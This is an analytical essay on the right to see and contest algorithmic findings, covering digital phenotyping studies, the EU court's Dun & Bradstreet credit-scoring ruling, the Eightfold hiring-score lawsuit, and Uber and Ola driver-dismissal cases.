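There is little direct evidence of how much people change their behavior. *Anything that would help is a positive development* describes a phone study of people with and without type 2 diabetes, some of whom felt pushed to be more active just by taking part. Pedometers have consistently affected how people behave. But *Design and feasibility of smartphone-based digital phenotyping for long-term mental health monitoring*, a study of adolescents, argues that the effect of being observed is small and fades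 quickly. It cites research in which health workers followed hygiene rules better while openly watched, but the improvement ended within an hour of the observer leaving. That example isn't very reassuring, because a phone stays with the person it monitors. It also concerns only being watched, and telling people what was concluded about them could easily have a stronger effect.

### Different people, different preferences

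The *American Journal of Bioethics* published nine replies to Shen and colleagues. One of them, *Respecting the Value-Laden Nature of Participant Preferences* (2024), welcomes their framework but emphasizes the values behind participants' preferences. Two people recovering from alcoholism might both rate an alert outside a bar as accurate, but one might be grateful for it and the other humiliated. A research team can't resolve that difference by rating the benefit as high or low for everyone. Another reply, *Potential iatrogenic effects of returning individual research results from digital phenotyping* (2024), concerns harm that disclosure itself may cause.

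A third reply was about "personalized roadmaps". *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care*, published in January 2026, describes how these could work. When patients consent to monitoring, they agree with their carers and clinicians which measurements to share, when to share them, and what combination of signs should prompt a call. A patient might mention that she usually sends fewer texts before her mood drops, a pattern the software could take months to detect.

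This seems better than a single rule for everyone, but it would take a lot of staff time, and people may not know in advance what they will want. *Returning individual wearable sensor results to participants* notes that most research on the subject has asked people about results they never received. UK Biobank's volunteers had received theirs, and a third of those asked twice still changed their minds about whether researchers should always tell people. Any such plan should therefore be easy to revise.

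The plan also covers what happens when the software's findings contradict the patient's account. This rarely happens with genetic findings, because people can't feel whether they carry a variant. But if a phone's location data suggests that someone in recovery spent four hours in a bar, she knows whether she was drinking or working a shift there, so telling her is the quickest way to find out whether the software is wrong.

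She may need that chance for more than her health. Shen and colleagues warn that some of these findings could lead participants to be prosecuted or lose their jobs, and that the law may require researchers to report certain things, such as child abuse. They don't settle when a researcher should pass results to emergency services or an employer. If her employer got the finding about the bar before she did, she might have to explain herself to someone who already believed it.

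## Refused credit: what an Austrian case requires an explanation to contain

Medical researchers can largely decide what to tell participants. A company that scores people's creditworthiness in the European Union has less choice, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people demand information about automated decisions that affect them. In February 2025, in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract, the EU's highest court ruled on how much information they can demand.

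### Very good credit, and no contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the EU calls her CK in its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

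The agency had given CK a score and said it had applied "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was not enough. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told her nothing new since losing the case.

CK went back to court, and this time the court appointed an expert to work out what she needed to see. The expert listed four things:

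- the data about her that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data get the same value, as when everyone in their thirties gets the same points for age.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the agency's account was true. She had good reason to check, because the information the agency had sent her showed very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently rated her unable to pay €10 a month. Even a full explanation of the good score would not have told her why she was refused a contract.

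### When a score counts as a decision

The Viennese court referred its questions in 2022 to the Court of Justice, which first had to decide a German case about another credit agency, SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

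This is much the same defence as Workday's claim that it is a software vendor and makes no decisions about job applicants. The Court of Justice rejected it for credit scores in December 2023. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how the score worked.

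The ruling leaves the meaning of "strongly" open to argument. If an employer sets a recruitment platform to reject everyone who scores below 6, its decisions clearly draw strongly on the score. This is less clear if a recruiter glances at the score and then reads the CV, and employers have an obvious incentive to say their recruiters do this.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

In CK's case the Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions, which legal scholars had disputed for years. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), this means the person can understand which of their data the company used and how.

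A company can't satisfy this by sending a formula or by describing every step of the calculation. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK its formula, she would not have known what number it had put in for her address or what total she needed, and she might not have understood the formula. The Court also refused to accept complexity as an excuse, so a company with a complicated system has to find a simple way to explain it.

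The Court suggested that one such way was to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. It added that she could use her general right of access to check that the data were correct and to obtain the assessment the phone operator had relied on. If that assessment differed from the good score she had received, the agency would have to explain the difference.

The Viennese expert's list was meant to let CK check the agency's account, whereas the Court mainly asked whether she could understand it. A formula explains little to most people, but it is useful evidence because CK could hire somebody to run her data through it. The Court held only that a formula is not enough, so the Viennese court could presumably still order the agency to hand it over along with an explanation. Without the formula, CK would struggle to find out if the agency sent her a short, clear letter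 that was wrong.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit agency's weights may well qualify. Austrian law went further and generally denied people a right of access if access would reveal a trade secret.

The Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket exclusion like this. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that particular case and decides how much the person may see. It can order partial disclosure, but the person should not be left with no information.

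This seems a sensible compromise, since the company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. A court could also inspect the expert's list of other people's scores without showing it to CK. But she would have to trust the court's reading of evidence she could not see, and few people would persist through such a slow process over a phone contract. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the ruling in Luxembourg, which still left the Viennese court to decide what the agency had to give her.

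### The rights a refused borrower can use

A refused borrower would normally start with the right of access. Anyone can ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and get a copy, and drivers for ride-hailing apps have gone to court to get theirs. CK's case confirms that the right also covers a profile the company has generated itself. In Europe, the person investigated can often see the finding as well as the data behind it, if they know whom to ask.

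The right to information about the logic is narrower. The GDPR guarantees it for decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies must also tell people, without being asked, that such decision-making exists.

The GDPR bans these fully automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it. The Court of Justice of the EU treated the explanation as a way to exercise these rights, because people can't effectively contest a decision whose reasons they don't understand.

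Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. If an organisation makes a decision based on such a system's output, and the decision significantly harms somebody, that person can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This applies even if a human made the final decision, so an employer could not avoid it by pointing out that a recruiter had looked at the score. But the organisation that has to give the explanation may know little about how the vendor's software works.

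### What the EU is changing

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed on a new timetable for high-risk systems (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission had proposed delaying the rules for systems such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest. The deal also sets the start date for a duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*).

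Article 86 is in a different chapter from the rules the Commission wanted to delay. But it covers only systems that those rules class as high-risk, so a refused borrower probably can't rely on it until the rules take effect.

The Commission also proposed changing the GDPR through its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that people could then use the right of access only for data protection purposes. A borrower who wanted her file in order to sue over a refused loan might get nothing. It also complained that the proposal would make fully automated decisions easier.

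The member states have pushed back on some of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the change to the rules on automated decisions. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would let companies refuse requests if they could show that the intention was abusive, such as asking for data only to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation. It also counts requests intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as abusive. A company could try to use this provision against a borrower gathering evidence for a lawsuit, though it might be harmless in practice.

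The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but the Parliament had not yet settled its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expected it to do so in February. The Parliament's talks have since paused because of a split in its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The GDPR rights that CK used are therefore unchanged.

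### A true explanation that hides a mistake

The Court's suggestion about different data resembles the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. A lender tells a rejected applicant something like "with an income of €54,000 you would have been accepted". To find such a statement, a program looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that reverses the decision. The lender doesn't have to reveal its formula, and the applicant gets an explanation she can understand and perhaps act on.

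Ana, an invented applicant, seeks credit from a lender with a very simple scoring system. Applicants start with 20 points, gain one for each €1,000 of income and two for each year at their address, and lose 12 for each default on record. Ana needs 60 points. The lender's file on her shows two defaults, but they belong to another woman with the same name.

| | Lender's file | Correct data |
|---|---|---|
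| Starting points | 20 | 20 |
| Income of €34,000 | 34 | 34 |
| Five years at her address | 10 | 10 |
| Defaults | −24 (two) | 0 (none) |
| Total | 40 | 64 |

The lender tells Ana that she would have been accepted with an income of €54,000. This is true, because the higher income would add 20 points and bring her score to 60. The explanation is also clear and concise, but it might lead her to look for a better-paid job when she only needs to correct her file.

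A different counterfactual would have exposed the mistake. If the lender had told Ana "with no defaults you would have been accepted", she would have replied that she had never defaulted. But the lender chooses which counterfactual to send. It may have a good reason to prefer one about income, since the explanation is supposed to give people something to do and they can't change their past defaults.

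If Ana can see the data in her file, she doesn't depend on that choice. She will notice the two defaults, and if she can also test the system with the correct data, she will learn that they caused the refusal. She needs the test because not every error changes the result. With an income of €28,000, she would have scored only 58 even without the defaults, so correcting the file would not have got her this loan.

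### What would overturn the decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate two things a refused applicant might want. She may accept the decision and ask what to change to succeed next time, which is called recourse, or she may think the decision is wrong and want to contest it. Counterfactuals suit recourse because they take the lender's data and model as given.

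A counterfactual wouldn't prove that Ana should have got the loan. It might show her that somebody almost identical would have got it, and she could object that such similar people deserve the same treatment. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even if she is right, this proves only that the system makes a mistake somewhere near her case, and the mistake might be lending to the other person. A sharp line is also sometimes justified, as between applicants aged 17 and 18.

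Freiesleben and colleagues propose holding lenders to their own standards. Suppose a lender's policy is to accept anyone whose true chance of repaying, p(x), is above some threshold τ. The lender has only an estimate of that chance, p̂, and a record of the applicant's data, x̃, which may contain errors. It therefore accepts her if p̂(x̃) > τ. A challenge can show that the record is wrong, as in Ana's case. To make such challenges possible, they want applicants to see their data and to have "what-if" access, meaning they can try a limited number of alternative inputs and see the results.

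A challenge can also cast doubt on the estimate. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, so equally good models can disagree about the same person. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in equally defensible ways, and 35 would accept Ana while 65 would refuse her. Whichever decision is right, at least 35 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. Ana could not calculate this herself, so the lender would have to tell her. This disagreement is a reason to review her case more than a reason to lend to her, because good models will always disagree about some borderline applicants.

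Some challenges rest on facts the system didn't use. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Testing the software wouldn't help her if it can't accept these as input, so she needs a person who will read them.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to this kind of evidence. The right of access covers the data, but the Court's suggestion about varying the data falls short of what-if access because the company can choose which variation to describe.

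### Do people with evidence win?

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) makes a similar argument from 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Stewart recorded how much evidence about the system the challengers had obtained and whether they won. A win could be a judgment, an official finding against the organisation or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Still open |
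|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

In the finished cases, challengers with some evidence won 93% of the time, compared with 9% for those with none. All six who lost despite full access were suing online platforms, which an American law shields from liability for much of what their users post, however strong the evidence.

These figures don't show that giving people evidence would make them win. Stewart warns that the cases that reach a court or regulator are unusual, and only 11 of the finished cases involved no access. The coding may also exaggerate the gap. Stewart coded all the cases alone and counted borderline ones as partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system. People who can do that probably have stronger cases already.

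The cases are more useful for showing what kinds of evidence matter. In one, a US government agency obtained $365,000 from the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose software filtered out job applicants over 55. The agency found the pattern by comparing results across applicants. A rejected applicant who saw only her own file would have found nothing wrong with it. For the same reason, the Viennese expert's list of other people's scores was worth asking for.

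Stewart's remedy is close to what-if access. People could submit altered inputs and see whether the outcome changes, without suing or seeing inside the model. Stewart also lists obstacles that evidence alone can't remove, such as having nowhere to appeal, or winning but getting no correction. CK faced something like the second obstacle when Vienna declined to enforce her first victory.

### Would people game the score?

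A common objection is that people who know how their scores work will raise them without becoming more likely to repay.

The objection is a weak reason not to show people their own data. Learning that her file contains two defaults doesn't help Ana cheat. The expert gave CK's date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score, and people are unlikely to move just to get a €10 phone contract.

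The concern that applicants could game the model has more force against what-if tests. Ana's lender uses one starting value and three weights, so she could work out the whole formula from four well-chosen tests if each one returned a score. She would then know exactly how much income to claim. But the lender can ask for payslips, and if she really does earn more, she is probably a safer borrower and the lender has lost nothing. The inputs most at risk are those that are easy to change and have no effect on repayment. If a model favoured people who apply before noon, applicants who learned this could simply apply earlier, and the time of application would no longer help predict repayment. A lender might reasonably want to keep such a rule secret, but it would also have trouble defending the rule to applicants who were marked down for applying later.

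Even a little cheating could be expensive for lenders. Suppose a lender earns €500 on each loan that a customer repays and loses €5,000 on each default. If testing allowed 50 wrongly refused people to borrow and repay, the lender would gain €25,000, but it would lose the same amount if five people cheated and defaulted. This helps explain why lenders might resist such testing, although the calculation leaves out the harm that the refusals did to the 50 people.

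For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, and they still rely on credit scores, so explanations don't seem to make scoring unworkable. We can't tell from that experience what would happen if applicants could test the system freely. A cautious lender could allow Ana only a few tests, answer each with "accepted" or "refused" instead of a score, and check her documents before paying out. She could still find out that she was refused because of the two defaults.

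## Job applicants: the lawsuit over Eightfold's candidate scores

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 American law, covers reports on job applicants as well as borrowers. For example, an employer that buys a background check normally has to show it to the applicant before rejecting her because of it. In January 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, arguing that the Act also covers its candidate scores. Eightfold denies this. If the plaintiffs are right, American applicants are entitled to see some of what hiring software concludes about them.

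### What the plaintiffs allege

Bhaumik has worked in project management for over ten years. In July 2025 she applied to Microsoft for a senior job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. Like Kistler, she had seen Eightfold's name only in a web address, according to the plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*.

The complaint alleges that Eightfold gathers applicants' social media profiles, location data and internet activity, and combines this data with what the applicants submit. It cites Eightfold's privacy policy, which lists LinkedIn and GitHub among the company's sources and mentions inferences about a person's attitudes, intelligence and predispositions. The resulting labels include "team player" and "introvert", according to *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a summary by the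 law firm Akin.

It is less clear what Eightfold gathered about the two plaintiffs. Their lawyers make claims about this "upon information and belief", which means they think the claims are true but have no direct knowledge. The lawyers are unlikely to know much more at this stage, because the women never saw their reports, which is why they are suing.

The complaint quotes a post in which one of Eightfold's engineers explained how the software calculates a score. A language model first compares the CV with the job description by meaning, so a machine learning engineer at a finance start-up can match an advert for a data scientist at an insurer. The software then calculates more specific features, such as how many of the required skills the applicant has, whether her past job titles lead naturally to this one, how likely she is to join such a company, and how closely she resembles the hiring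 manager and high-performing staff. Finally, it combines these features into a prediction based on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. The score runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, and recruiters can sort applicants by it.

According to the complaint, neither woman received a separate notice that anyone would compile a report on her, a copy of the report before the employer turned her down, or a chance to correct it. The complaint also alleges that the women could not opt out without weakening their applications.

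### Eightfold's answer

Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports. In July it called the Act "a lasting solution — just to a different problem" and said that it neither compiles dossiers on applicants from third-party sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

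The Act regulates "consumer reporting agencies", meaning businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people, usually for a fee, to supply reports on them to others. Eightfold's argument that it isn't one is strongest if its software only analyses what the employer already has. A company that sells spreadsheets doesn't become an agency when a customer uses one to rank applicants. But if Eightfold adds material from LinkedIn, or uses what it learned from other employers' applicants, it looks more like an agency.

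The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took roughly this view in 2024. Its guidance said that a developer could count as an agency if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out that the withdrawal did not change the Act.

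The two sides therefore disagree about the facts as well as the law. When judges decide whether to dismiss a case this early, they generally assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so even if the case goes forward, the plaintiffs will still have to prove what Eightfold collected.

The lawyer Jon Polenberg argues in TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) that this is a matter for legislators, not courts. He has a point, because parts of the Act fit hiring scores badly. But the Act's definitions don't depend on the technology, and members of Congress already worried in 1970 that a computer error could make someone unemployable.

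Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the arguments on August 4, 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green published its survey some weeks later, and she appears not to have ruled by early December. The plaintiffs seek damages under the Act, which allows $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. If a million applicants had valid claims, the minimum would be $100 million.

### How the Act makes employers disclose a report

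If the Act applies, the employer and the agency have to follow a fixed procedure:

1. The employer tells the applicant that it may obtain a report on her, in a document that contains nothing else, and she agrees in writing.
2. The employer certifies to the agency that it has done this, that it will follow the third step, and that it won't use the report to discriminate illegally. Only then may the agency supply the report.
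3. Before the employer rejects her even partly because of the report, it gives her a copy and a written description of her rights.
4. When it does reject her, it sends her a notice with the agency's name and contact details.
5. She can ask the agency for the information in her file, most of its sources, and the names of employers that obtained a report on her in the past two years.
6. She can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The agency has to investigate, correct any mistakes and inform the employer.

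The first three steps come from the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*. The lawsuit is mainly about the second, because the plaintiffs are suing Eightfold rather than the employers. They allege that Eightfold supplied reports without obtaining the certificates, so employers did not have to promise applicants the other steps.

The third step is the most valuable to an applicant, because she sees the report while the employer can still change its mind. According to a Senate report on the original bill, someone who doesn't know why he was turned down "has no opportunity to be confronted with the charges against him". Vredenburgh draws the same reason for disclosure from Kafka. The Act requires a copy of the report itself because a general notice wouldn't tell an applicant what she had to answer.

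Congress made some exceptions. For certain transport jobs, such as driving trucks between states, an employer that has dealt with the applicant only remotely has up to three business days after rejecting them to notify them, and must provide a copy of the report only if they ask for it. Kistler also applied online, but for a job in product management, so this exception would not cover her. The Act also largely exempts reports produced by investigations of suspected employee misconduct.

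Even where the third step applies, the Act doesn't specify how long the employer must wait after sending the copy. An agency normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, but Bhaumik received her rejection in two days. An employer could lose its other candidates by waiting a month for every dispute. If it waited only a few days, though, it might fill the job before the agency corrected any errors, and the correction would help the applicant only with her next application.

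It is also unclear when an employer has rejected an applicant. The complaint alleges that recruiters typically look only at highly ranked candidates, so there may be no point at which anyone decides to reject the others. The plaintiffs therefore treat a low ranking as itself an adverse action. Taken literally, this would require the employer to send an applicant her score before the software had calculated it. Under a more workable version, she would see the data before scoring and the score before the employer closes her application.

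### The score may not be in the file

An applicant can ask an agency for her file, but under the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers*, her right to see it does not extend to "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". Borrowers have a separate right to their credit score, the range of possible scores, and usually up to four main factors that lowered the score. This right covers only scores that predict how people will handle credit, so a job applicant can't use it to get her candidate score.

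A court might decide that a hiring score falls outside the exclusion. Eightfold has said that its model "predicts the match" between a candidate and a job, which makes the score sound like a predictor, but it has also said that the score is not a stand-alone score for the candidate. An applicant could argue that the score is therefore neither a risk score nor a predictor relating to her alone. Eightfold could use the same description to argue that the score isn't a report on her.

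The requirement to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them has no written exception for scores. If Eightfold's score is part of a report, PayPal would have had to show it to Kistler before using it to reject her, even though Eightfold might have been allowed to withhold it if she had asked.

The two rights could work well together. Suppose an employer receives only a score of 2.5 for an applicant. Her copy of that report shows just the number, which gives her nothing to correct. She then asks the agency for her file and finds that the software took her career history from an old LinkedIn page that leaves out her current job. She can now dispute that mistake, and she knows the employer relied on a score that may reflect it.

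She still wouldn't know how much the missing job mattered. A list of the main factors that lowered her score, like the one borrowers can get, would help. Eightfold should be able to provide one, since its engineer describes the company's method as explainable.

### Notice, explanation or the report itself

Newer American laws on AI in hiring mostly require less than this. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to give notice and to have their tools audited for bias. From October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to disclose the AI product's trade name, the kinds of personal data it analyses and how it assesses that data, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

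A notice that names the product is much more useful than one that only mentions "AI", because the applicant then knows whom to ask for more information. Illinois proposed rules in May 2026 that would have made employers name both the product and its developer, but withdrew them in June.

Notice laws are also hard for applicants to enforce. An applicant who gets no notice can't tell whether the employer has no such software or is ignoring the law. Regulators therefore have to look for violations themselves. State auditors criticised New York City's enforcement in December 2025.

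California's rules on automated decision-making technology will go further from January 1, 2027. Applicants will be able to ask about a system's logic and output, and employers will have to offer an opt-out or document why an exception applies. But these duties apply only when technology replaces human decision-making, so an employer has an incentive to say that a recruiter made the choice, as under the European rules on automated decisions.

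The three levels of disclosure give an applicant quite different things:

| What she receives | What she learns | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Employer uses software to assess applicants | Whether it affected her |
| Logic and output | Her result and roughly how the software reached it | The data, unless she can also see her file |
| Report and file | What the employer saw, and the data and sources behind it | Evidence that the score predicts anything |

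The fullest level also takes the most work. If an employer rejects 499 of 500 applicants for one job partly because of their scores, emailing them their reports costs almost nothing. But if 1 in 20 applicants disputes something, somebody has to investigate about 25 disputes for that one job. Some of that work would be useful later, because Eightfold allegedly keeps applicants' data and can use it when they apply for other jobs.

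It is hard to predict how many people would dispute their reports. LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026) quotes Kistler telling the *New York Times*, "I deserve to know what's being collected about me." But people who sue are probably more determined than most applicants. As with genetic results, fewer people may follow up when it takes effort, and an applicant who has already found another job may not bother.

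An employer could tell every applicant that a score exists and let them choose whether to open it. Somebody applying for dozens of jobs could then avoid seeing discouraging scores but would still know where to find them. If the employer recorded how many people opened their scores, disputed them and got a correction, it would learn whether the disclosure was helping.

### When nobody knows whether the score works

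Geneticists usually withhold a finding until they have good evidence that it is valid. It isn't clear that a hiring score would meet that standard. Eightfold says, in marketing quoted in the complaint, that its model learns from outcomes such as who got interviews, offers or hires. These outcomes are decisions by employers and candidates, and may be weak evidence of who would do the job well.

Suppose recruiters used to interview 30% of applicants from famous companies and 10% of equally able applicants from obscure ones. A model trained on those decisions would give the first group higher scores. The scores would accurately predict who gets interviewed, but a recruiter would be wrong to treat them as a measure of ability.

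Using the scores can make this problem harder to see. If recruiters read only the top of the list, low scorers will rarely get hired, and the records will seem to confirm that they were weak candidates. Eightfold advertises that its platform learns from "every talent decision", so decisions influenced by its scores could shape later ones.

The scores may still be useful, since the right skills surely matter for many jobs and Eightfold also compares applicants with high-performing employees. The complaint cites no study of how well the scores predict performance, but the plaintiffs don't need one because the lawsuit is about disclosure.

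Existing legal checks can also miss a score that doesn't predict job performance. The Act requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their information as accurate as possible. This helps when an agency reports someone else's criminal record, but software could correctly calculate a score from accurate data and the score could still be unrelated to how the applicant would perform. A bias audit can miss the same fault. A program that gave applicants random scores would treat men and women equally on average, but it would be useless for deciding whom to hire.

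An employer may act on a doubtful score whether or not the applicant sees it, whereas nobody except the person tested acts on a doubtful genetic result. The closest equivalent to the genetic rule is therefore to withhold the score from the employer until somebody has shown that it works.

Employers could object that they have to choose applicants somehow, and that a tired recruiter skimming 500 CVs may do worse than mediocre software, yet nobody demands a validity study of the recruiter. This is a good argument for comparing the software with the method it would replace instead of expecting it to be perfect, but somebody still has to make that comparison.

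One way to test the scores is to have the software score every applicant but hide the scores from recruiters, who hire as they did before. A year later, the employer checks whether the high scorers it hired are doing better than the low scorers. Because the recruiters chose without the scores, they will probably have hired some of each. Whoever judges the new employees' work should not know their scores either.

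A single employer might struggle to tell whether the scores predict job performance. If 60% of high scorers and 55% of low scorers turn out to be good at the job, the employer would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few employers hire that many people for similar jobs, but a vendor with over 100 customers could combine their results, so it makes sense to put most of the burden of testing on the vendor.

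The vendor should also publish what it finds, because outsiders may otherwise have trouble getting the evidence. In the separate lawsuit against Workday, a magistrate judge held in May 2026 that legal privilege may protect some bias-testing data that the company prepared at its lawyers' direction. Epstein Becker Green reports that the plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying facts about how the tools performed, but would have to analyze them themselves. A rejected applicant who has no lawyer and only their own score could not do that analysis.

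If an employer uses an unproven score anyway, it should show the applicant her score and tell her that nobody has established how well it predicts performance. The warning might make a low score less discouraging, and it would give her a reason to ask for a human to read her application. An employer that runs a silent trial and tells applicants about it has a better case for withholding their scores, because nobody uses the scores to decide who gets the job.

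## Employees: findings used to discipline or dismiss

Employers also investigate people who already work for them. A worker whom software wrongly flags for fraud can lose her income overnight and may have to explain the accusation to her next employer, whereas a rejected applicant loses the chance of a job. The best-documented cases involve drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, who took both companies to court in Amsterdam. The city's Court of Appeal decided three of these cases on the same day in April 2023.

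### Uber's fraud flags

One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber told them the decision was final. Three of them got messages with no details of what they had allegedly done wrong, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group that supported the drivers, reports in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) that Uber also wrote to a driver that it might notify the police.

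Uber said its software only raised suspicions of fraud. The software applied dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, a lower court had accepted this as meaningful human review. But the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown how qualified the reviewers were or how they had influenced the outcome, and there was no sign that anyone had asked three of the drivers for their side. The court decided that the review of those three drivers' cases was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated their dismissals as fully automated.

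The remaining driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which made it plausible to the court that a human had really made the decision. The court limited the GDPR right to an explanation to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Metikoš (2023) objects in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human has the last word. The criticism is fair, since an interview is not much use to a driver who doesn't know what the software found. But the ruling gives companies a reason to talk to drivers before dismissing them, which may help an innocent driver more than an explanation afterwards.

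In the Ola case, three drivers asked for their "fraud probability scores" and "earning profiles", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Worker Info Exchange says that Ola used both in automated decisions about work and fares. A driver with a bad fraud score could therefore have received worse trips for months without anyone accusing him of anything. He might never have noticed this penalty, whereas a driver who loses his account knows that something has happened.

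### What the court ordered and what Uber disclosed

The court ordered Uber to give the three drivers the personal data behind its decision so that they could check its accuracy. Uber and Ola also had to explain the main factors in their automated decisions and how much weight each generally carried. The explanation had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

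Both companies had argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help people get around their fraud checks, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court explains. The court replied that they could protect their secrets without withholding everything. It also rejected Ola's argument that the drivers were abusing their rights because a union and a campaign group were helping them.

Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 a lower court in Amsterdam found that it had still not explained the automated part of its decisions to two of the drivers, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU. Uber had only told them more about the human review, and argued again that the dismissals were not automated. The penalty had reached €584,000, at €4,000 a day for 146 days, and was still growing. The judge suggested that Uber might be withholding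 information to avoid giving "an insight into its business and revenue model".

The same court accepted Uber's explanation to another driver, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*. Uber could evidently give an adequate explanation when it wanted to, which makes its security argument less convincing. No similar penalty against Ola seems to have become public, but this doesn't prove Ola complied. Ola closed its British service in 2024.

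A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for suspending drivers automatically without properly informing them, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case covered 2018 to 2022 and included drivers whom Uber's systems had flagged for suspected detours to raise fares. It began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator, CNIL.

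Uber is appealing the fine. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that humans reviewed every permanent one, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. If Uber is right about the numbers, the fine may well be too large, but each of those drivers still needed a way to respond.

Drivers can also pool the data disclosed to them. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* describes a collective claim that a foundation brought against Uber in 2026 over automated pay and trip allocation. The foundation obtained trip data through drivers' access requests and hired economists, who estimated that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the data had come to earn less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average. This is the claimants' own preliminary estimate, which Uber may dispute. But no driver could have made it from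 a single file, so disclosure can be more useful to a group than to each person in it.

### California's notice after the decision

California has chosen a narrower kind of disclosure. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work, partly because of its "unfocused notification" requirements, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. State senator Jerry McNerney returned with a revised bill, SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, and which takes effect on July 1, 2027.

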